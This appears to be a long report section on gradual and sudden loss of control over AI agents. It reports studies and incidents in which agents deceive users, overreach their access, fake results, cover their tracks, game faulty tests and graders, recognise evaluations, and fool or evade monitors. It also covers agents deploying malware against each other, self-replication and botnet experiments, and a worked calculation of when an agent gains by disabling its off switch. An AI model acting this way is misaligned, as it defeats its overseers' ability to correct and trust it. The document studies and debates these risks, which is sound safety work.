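In a gradual loss of control, people hand over decisions to AI one at a time, usually for sensible reasons, until they can't take them back without doing themselves great harm. Suppose a bank lets agents write and check all its software. Ten years later, it may employ nobody who understands that software. The bank could still switch the agents off, but it might have to close soon afterwards.

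Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, expects something like this at AI companies. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he compares their staff today to managers of AI employees. If the companies automate their research, he thinks people will be more like the board of a company made up entirely of AIs, and will depend on explanations that AIs write. Anthropic sees a similar risk outside AI companies, because today's institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough. Where agents are faster or cheaper, they may replace people altogether.

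AI companies have already taken a step in this direction. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the same Senate hearing that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems because agents work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail (reported in Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

A gradual loss of control would not count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, which requires a single incident. But it would make a sudden loss harder to reverse, because fewer people would understand the systems they had to repair. Gradual loss is also hard to measure, though an organisation could check for it roughly by switching off its agents for a week and seeing what it could no longer do.

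### METR's study of four AI companies

The broadest check of the conditions for a sudden loss of control is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May. METR studied whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR combined this with its own tests and public documents, and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. These correspond closely to ability, disposition and opportunity in this report.

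The results on ability were mixed. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. An agent would need all three to survive a shutdown, because the company trying to stop it would be its adversary.

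METR's main evidence on disposition is a list of 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. The agents' actions included escaping test environments, giving themselves extra access rights, inventing results and trying to cover their tracks, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts. METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and deception.

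In 25 of the 44 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

The list is a collection of striking cases, so it doesn't show how often agents misbehave. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests. METR had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the most interesting. Another 21 incidents came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from anonymous companies. Anthropic's share may be large only because it publishes more detail than its rivals.

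METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*. That week Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked the country's national healthcare database.

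METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. This is the most reassuring finding in the study, though it depends on what companies noticed and disclosed.

On opportunity, METR found that the best models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a monitor that reads this reasoning would probably detect a plot. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, the nearest equivalent to a model's written reasoning. This protection works only if companies run the monitors,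 and OpenAI hadn't run them on the tests that led to the July attack.

A simple mistake can also give a model the opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model reached the internet and broke into an outside organisation's systems, according to a statement quoted on the blog Pixel Envy. That is about one in 47,000, so a company running a million tests at that rate would see about 21 incidents. Anthropic says the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. These cases are therefore better evidence of careless testing than of a disposition to attack real companies.

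METR judged that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made stopping it a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

The study's terms favoured the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public hearing about it, and they could remove or anonymise non-public information. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor especially relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but the published account is probably somewhat less critical than the evidence would support.

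The July attack broadly fits METR's judgement. Agents ran an operation that their developer didn't know about, and people ended it once they understood what was happening. The finding that agents could not survive a determined effort to stop them is now the one that most needs retesting, because it describes models from early 2026. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in November that models' abilities are getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

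### Cheating that spreads between agents

A catastrophe might need thousands of agents to misbehave together, so it matters whether one agent's misconduct can spread to others. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested this in 17 experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

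In some conditions the agents worked alone. In others they could open a record of their teammates' submissions. A program had labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
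| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents seem to have learned from the cheat's label that the system would tolerate the cheat, which explains why changing only the label changed their behaviour so much. They also seem to have learned a working method from the code, which may be why a third of them copied cheats that a reviewer had turned down.

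Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents also cheated without one. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. He traced most of this cheating to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 agents that saw this sentence and no other agent's work, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that started with an empty record and didn't see the sentence.

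He also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' unlabelled work. After he planted one agent that cheated persistently, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. In teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. When a cheat was labelled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when it had no label.

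Some of the results limit the finding. Agents in the networks never cheated on the second problem Vaid tried, across 3,055 submissions. The habit also mostly didn't carry over to a new agent. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

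This can happen quickly in a larger group of agents. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a case at Google DeepMind in which 100 agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, a way to exploit the flaw had spread through their shared library, and the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

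It is less clear how much the July agents corrupted one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the hidden message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have done more to attract agents already inclined to misbehave than to change well-behaved ones. Vaid controlled what each agent saw, so his experiments are better evidence that exposure causes cheating. But gaming a faulty test is much less serious than attacking a company, and nobody has shown that a willingness to attack spreads as easily. Developers who test agents one at a time can therefore badly underestimate how much a group of them will misbehave.

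### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

None of these agents seems to have sought power for its own sake. Steve Omohundro in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, argued that systems may seek power anyway, because very different goals give them the same reasons to do so. Suppose a system chooses whatever action best serves its goal. It can't serve the goal if someone switches it off or changes the goal, and more money and computing power would help it achieve most goals. It would therefore tend to avoid shutdown and gather resources, even if its goal were as harmless as proving theorems. Philosophers call these aims instrumental goals, because the system pursues them only as means to its original goal.

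To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, but a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it could secretly disable the off switch without risk, its chance would rise to 90%. If the attempt carried a 30% risk that people would notice and shut the agent down, its chance would fall to 63%, so it would do better to leave the switch alone. With a 10% risk, its chance would be 81%, so by this argument it should try.

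The agent has the same goal in every case, and only its chance of getting away with interfering with the switch changes. Good behaviour by weak agents is therefore only limited evidence of how strong ones will behave. The calculation also assumes that the agent cares only about its task. An agent with a firm enough aversion to overriding people would leave the switch alone at any level of risk, and producing that aversion is a major aim of alignment research.

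Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the argument in 2021. They showed that in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. But the theorem applies only to ideal strategies, which training doesn't produce.

Many critics start from that gap. A trained model may have learned many habits without an overall goal to maximise. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the July agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", and that they communicated because training had rewarded it (Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, warns against inferring plots from models' written reasoning, because that reasoning may not reflect how a model reached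 its answer.

Misra's explanation and Omohundro's argument are more compatible than they look. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks may teach it a general habit of removing obstacles, including an off switch. The agent doesn't need a conscious plan or a wish to live to do this. In July, some agents gave up their own chances for the sake of the group, which is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in each agent, but not against a drive to finish the group's task.

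In an experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, to rewrite a shared program in another programming language, but gave them conflicting objectives. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. The task was ordinary software work, but the agents resorted to sabotage because the others were in the way. The researchers arranged the conflict, but Anthropic says they modelled it on behaviour it had already seen in real use.

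A second objection is that agents misbehave only within their tasks. METR found that no agent had made an egregious grab for lasting power, which supports this objection and is the best reason to think that a sudden loss of control is not imminent. But most tasks so far have been short. A bank account or a spare copy of itself is of little use to an agent with an hour to solve a puzzle, but might be useful to one that has to run a business for a year. The same habits could therefore lead to more worrying behaviour as companies assign longer tasks.

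Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that an agent could, for example, arrange to run on computers rented from another company, where its developer couldn't unplug it. Investigators could look for early signs of this, such as agents acquiring accounts, money or computing power that would outlast their task. METR wants independent researchers to be able to rerun the models involved in serious incidents and search their training data, which would help show whether an agent would have gone further given the chance.

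### Amodei's warning about a lasting botnet

Incidents like July's could lead to catastrophe if equally misaligned but more capable agents took over the internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that a swarm of such agents could do this within six to twelve months. In his scenario, the agents would hold the internet in "a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked devices that takes orders from whoever hijacked them, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

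The agents would have to break into a great many devices, find somewhere to run that nobody could switch off, and replace the devices they lost. They would also have to keep running after their original task ended.

Security experts mostly reject the idea that a swarm could take over the whole internet. Misra told CBS News (*Could AI really take over the internet?*) that the internet runs on millions of routers from different manufacturers, with no central switch or single operating system to compromise. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel is more worried. He told Sabin (2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*) that a swarm could do damage worldwide by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Both could be right, since such an attack could leave most of the internet untouched.

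Computing power is probably a stronger constraint. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs little to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and chips to run it on. The provider can cut off a swarm that uses a commercial model, and somebody has to pay for the computing if the swarm uses an open-weight one. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

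Experiments that Anthropic published in October suggest that the need for computing power may constrain AI agents less than described above. Researchers ran a small model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, so hijacked household devices might supply some of that power. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues separately built an experimental worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that ran open-weight models on the computers it had compromised.

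Anthropic found that small models could do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves to new devices but struggled to do all of them reliably. Larger models completed the whole process on a simplified network from which the researchers had removed some of the security (The Korea Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026). Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had shown in May that several leading models could copy themselves between computers with deliberately planted flaws (Euronews, 2026). Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects real companies with even moderate monitoring to be much harder targets (Futurism, *Be Fruitful and Multiply*).

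These experiments don't quite support Amodei's version of the scenario, which involves a more capable swarm than the one in July. The most capable models need data-centre chips, which their developers or cloud companies can switch off, and models small enough to run on a TV box are much weaker. Anthropic suggests that a swarm might overcome this limit by stealing access to stronger models or breaking into data centres, but its experiments did not show a model spreading through commercial data centres.

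Anthropic also said that parts of the copying process could take days on weak hardware. A botnet that spreads this slowly can still grow if each device takes over more than one other, on average, before its owner cleans it. Suppose each hijacked device takes over a new one every five days and its owner cleans it after ten days on average. Each device then takes over two others, and the botnet doubles about once a week, growing from 1,000 devices to a million in about ten weeks. If owners cleaned their devices after four days, each would take over only 0.8 others on average and the botnet would die out. Few people check their televisions for viruses, so a botnet like this might last longest on cheap household devices.

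Experts do not agree on timing. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (March 2026) estimated that AI able to automate months-long hacking campaigns could be "a matter of years" away if past progress continued. In October, Anthropic projected that small models might be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the company's post, while Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood is unknown but not zero (Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*).

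A botnet could cause a catastrophe without taking over the internet. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, built by people from hundreds of thousands of poorly secured cameras and routers, cut off access to many of the best-known American websites for much of a day. A botnet that adapted to each device and tried to destroy data could do far more damage, perhaps as much as NotPetya did. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that his big worry is an industrial disaster caused by an out-of-control AI.

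A lasting botnet of cheap devices therefore seems plausible within the next few years, but a takeover of the whole internet seems much less plausible. The July agents showed no sign that they would have kept a botnet going after their test ended. But a criminal who wanted a lasting botnet could build a self-copying agent and release it on purpose. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents than about agents getting out of control by themselves.

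## When capability grows faster than alignment

In Amodei's scenario, the agents that take over the internet are far more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face but no better aligned. Whether such agents will exist depends on how fast AI companies make their models more capable and how fast they learn to align, monitor and contain them. Capability has grown much faster in 2026 than in previous years. Both Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubt that safety work can keep up unless companies slow down.

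### The acceleration of 2026

Companies build a model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Researchers then test it on text that they kept out of training and calculate its loss, also known as log-perplexity:

*loss = average of −ln(p)*

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki wrote in November 2026, gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and one of this year's models about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability for the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

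In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

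The steep part of the curve covers less than a year, and some of it may be OpenAI catching up after a delay. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of saved-up research and computing power within a few months. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and only in smaller part to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. If much of the drop was catching up, it should slow when OpenAI runs out of saved-up improvements.

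The curve may also exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects its shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress before 2026.

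METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

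This acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. Public models have improved fairly steadily, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders can't check it.

In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher's use of agents would have cost an outside customer $2,400 a day.

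Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees data like these as a reason for calm, because the length of task OpenAI's agents can do with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts of imminent superintelligence implied. He has a good case against those forecasts. But research can speed up a great deal without any agent working alone for months, because people can hand out thousands of short tasks and combine the results themselves. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is compatible with agents that still fail at most jobs longer than half a day.

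### What loss shows about dangerous abilities

Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure because new abilities have repeatedly appeared as loss fell. At a loss of about 0.99, models could hold a fluent conversation, and at about 0.91 they could reason productively in writing. Below 0.8, they developed what he calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. He expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

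Loss can therefore warn developers of danger, but it is a poor guide to what the danger is. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A biologist couldn't tell from a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code whether the model could help a novice make a virus. Developers would still need to test for that ability directly, and they can only test for dangers they have thought of.

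Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the losses of Anthropic's models in reply to Pachocki. The essay compared losses with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from IT之家's Chinese report on the essay, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

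| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different abilities, largely because OpenAI gave o3 much more reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures of capability show faster progress since 2023, apparently because of models like o3 that reason in writing before they answer. So models can become much more dangerous even while loss hardly changes.

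Loss also doesn't show how a model tends to behave. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The similar losses don't imply that a Microsoft agent would join such an attack, because how an agent behaves depends heavily on what its later training rewards.

Computing power, the measure that California uses, may work even less well. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. If his figure covers every stage of training, the act's definition excludes most of them.

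### A model with two speeds

Some simple arithmetic shows how safety work can fall behind even while it is speeding up. The numbers are invented.

Suppose each generation of models takes 12 months of capability research to develop, and learning to align, test and contain it takes 9 months of safety work. If both start together, the safety work finishes three months early. If AI then makes capability research four times as fast and safety work twice as fast, they take 3 months and 4.5 months, so each generation arrives 1.5 months before its safety work is finished.

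More generally, suppose AI multiplies the speed of capability research by *c* and the speed of safety work by *s*. Safety work is late whenever

*9 ÷ s > 12 ÷ c*

or, put another way, whenever *c* is more than about 1.33 times *s*. With capability research running four times as fast, safety work would have to run three times as fast to keep up.

The delay stays at 1.5 months only if a separate team can start on each generation as soon as its development begins. If one team has to finish with each generation before starting on the next, the delay grows. After a year, the team would have finished with two of the four generations developed. The fourth would not be ready until month 18, six months after it arrived.

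Waiting slows progress surprisingly little in this example. A company that took 4.5 months over each generation, instead of 3, would never release one early. It would still improve its models 2.7 times as fast as it did without AI.

There are too few real figures to show which side of the line companies are on. If capability research has doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, safety work in the example would have to be 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI says the weeks its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. That would be enough if speed rose in proportion to effort, but it rarely does, because new staff need training and some work can't be split up. The two figures also come from different companies. And the example's nine months may be too short for future models, which could take more work to align than today's.

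### Why safety work might fall behind

AI will speed up capability research more than safety work if the results of capability research are easier to check. In pretraining research, AI agents can test many ideas and keep the ones that lower the loss. No single number measures whether a model is aligned, because alignment depends on how the model would behave in situations that nobody has tried yet.

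In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could speed up, perhaps in 2027, as suddenly as mathematics did, because researchers have often overlooked simple insights for years. He expects AI to help with alignment too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

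Capability research can't be checked perfectly either. METR researchers found in March that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. Pretraining experiments also need expensive computers, whereas an agent can check a proof with little computing power. So capability research's advantage is real but may be smaller than the comparison with mathematics suggests.

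Oversight may also fail because the people and systems doing it are weaker than the system they oversee. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models oversight as a game between two players with ratings like those in chess. The chance of successful oversight falls as the overseen system's rating rises further above the overseer's. Under the standard chess formula, a player has an even chance against an equal, about a 24% chance against someone rated 200 points higher and about a 9% chance against someone rated 400 points higher. The exact relation depends on the task, and an overseer can have advantages that a chess player lacks, such as being able to read the other system's written reasoning or switch that system off.

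That first advantage may be shrinking. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when told to. In an experiment on four other models, METR found that a little extra training in following instructions raised this kind of control from 2.9% to 8.8% on tasks unlike those in the training. Both figures are low, but METR assumed that monitors could read a model's reasoning when it found that they would probably catch a plot at an AI company.

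Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were better at telling the two kinds apart, often by detecting that the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the tests and still be dangerous in use.

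This makes some apparently good results hard to interpret. Anthropic's automated score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, falls as its models get larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger models may be better aligned or, as Kaplan acknowledges, they may be better at recognising tests. Comparing the scores with how often each model misbehaves in ordinary use would help distinguish the two explanations.

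Competition can push a company to release a model even when it knows its safety work is behind. Suppose two companies are evenly matched, and either can win customers by releasing a model six weeks early. If both wait, neither loses anything. But each does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and end up evenly matched again, with less safety work done.

Anthropic's statements suggest that it feels this pressure. It warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary. Amodei has said that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. Still, Anthropic did hold the model back, so competitive pressure doesn't always prevent a delay.

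### What could close the gap

AI that does alignment research well would help most, because it would speed up safety work just as AI is already speeding up capability research. Some alignment problems have checkable answers. For example, one team can secretly train a model to have a harmful aim, and agents can then compete to identify it. The results give researchers a score to improve, though a method that finds planted aims may miss those that arise by accident.

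AI may not be able to speed up all of the work. Suppose it can speed up six of the nine months of safety work in the earlier example, and the other three are spent on human review and on watching how the model behaves over time. Even if AI does its part four times as fast, the whole job takes 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 months, which is still half the original time. If AI did its part instantly, the job would still take three months. Shortening the slowest human steps could therefore matter more than improving the agents.

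People would also have to trust the research. A misaligned model might sabotage work meant to correct it, and an aligned one might make mistakes that its overseers don't notice. The scientific plans that teams produced with Mythos 5.2 had errors of judgement throughout, and similar errors in a plan for aligning the next model could be dangerous. Using AI for alignment research is safest when people can check the result more easily than they could produce it.

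More capable models are also better to study. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to solve today's problems to learning human psychology from bacteria. He considers current models very valuable for research and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, each new generation might need less safety work as researchers learn what goes wrong.

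Companies can also strengthen their monitors along with their models. Kaplan thinks this would help companies catch specific misconduct, such as escapes from test environments or tampering with evaluations. It might also keep the capability gap between monitors and models from widening, though it wouldn't prove that a model is aligned.

Finally, limits on capability research could keep its speed closer to that of alignment research. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. Clever agents can't shorten a run much without more chips or better algorithms, though a company can overlap its runs. Pachocki expects AI to find better algorithms, so this limit may not last.

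### Pauses and proposals for a slower pace

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the weeks after the July attack. On 18 August it said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at that point.

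The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

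The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. They seem to have done more for containment than for alignment, because a halt order limits what a misaligned agent can do but doesn't change what it tries to do. The pauses also show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work at short notice and restart it, which critics of a slowdown might have doubted.

Amodei proposed a more general slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons: AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

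- every frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

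Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine how companies train models as well as the finished products. Examining training matters because the research model that led the July attack was never meant for release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed the same month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says AI companies agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for the safety of their systems. That agreement leaves open what the standards should be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord also advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The White House separately took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

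Pachocki proposes that companies agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to monitors that read models' written reasoning. This would make the pace of capability work depend on progress in safety, whereas a fixed waiting period might end before the safety work was done. He has not yet named a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

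Anthropic worries that companies would get around a limit on loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two ways they could do this. They could rely more on reinforcement learning, which raises capability without lowering loss and which taught OpenAI's agents some of the behaviors behind the July attack. Or they could use the waiting time to find better training methods, then make a sudden leap when the limit rose.

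Kaplan would instead combine several measures: tests of what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitors, data on how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. This combination would be harder to get around but harder to agree on. A company could pass most of the tests and argue about the rest. The two proposals could work together, with loss as an early warning and Kaplan's measures used to decide what happens next.

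Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. In the meantime, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research that makes future models more capable, though safety research can continue. It wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

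The earlier example gives a rough idea of what these waits might achieve if all capability research stopped during them. A 14-day wait would lengthen each step from 3 months to about 3.5, a month less than the safety work needs. A 60-day wait would lengthen it to about 5 months, which is enough. In practice, researchers would continue working with older models, so either wait would slow them less than this.

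The focus on use inside companies makes sense because the strongest models are often not public. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and internal tests have found them hard to contain or control. Some employees think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. The employees have seen models that METR's public tests don't cover, but their views can't replace published test results, and Axios did not say how many employees hold them.

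Some staff are debating whether to keep such models for internal use only. This would prevent customers from misusing them, but it wouldn't prevent another attack like July's, which began in a company's own tests. Internal use could also widen the gap between capability and alignment if the company used the models mainly to build better ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

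### Objections to slowing down

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a better model still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They put more weight on making society resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

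Their argument is convincing for the economy, where slow adoption gives people time to notice problems. It applies less well to AI companies, which adopt their own models almost immediately. What the agents did in July did not depend on any customer reorganising first. Attackers can also move quickly, as the spread of Artex showed, because criminals don't need institutional approval to adopt a new tool. Resilience would help in all these cases, and governments could pursue it while also slowing AI development.

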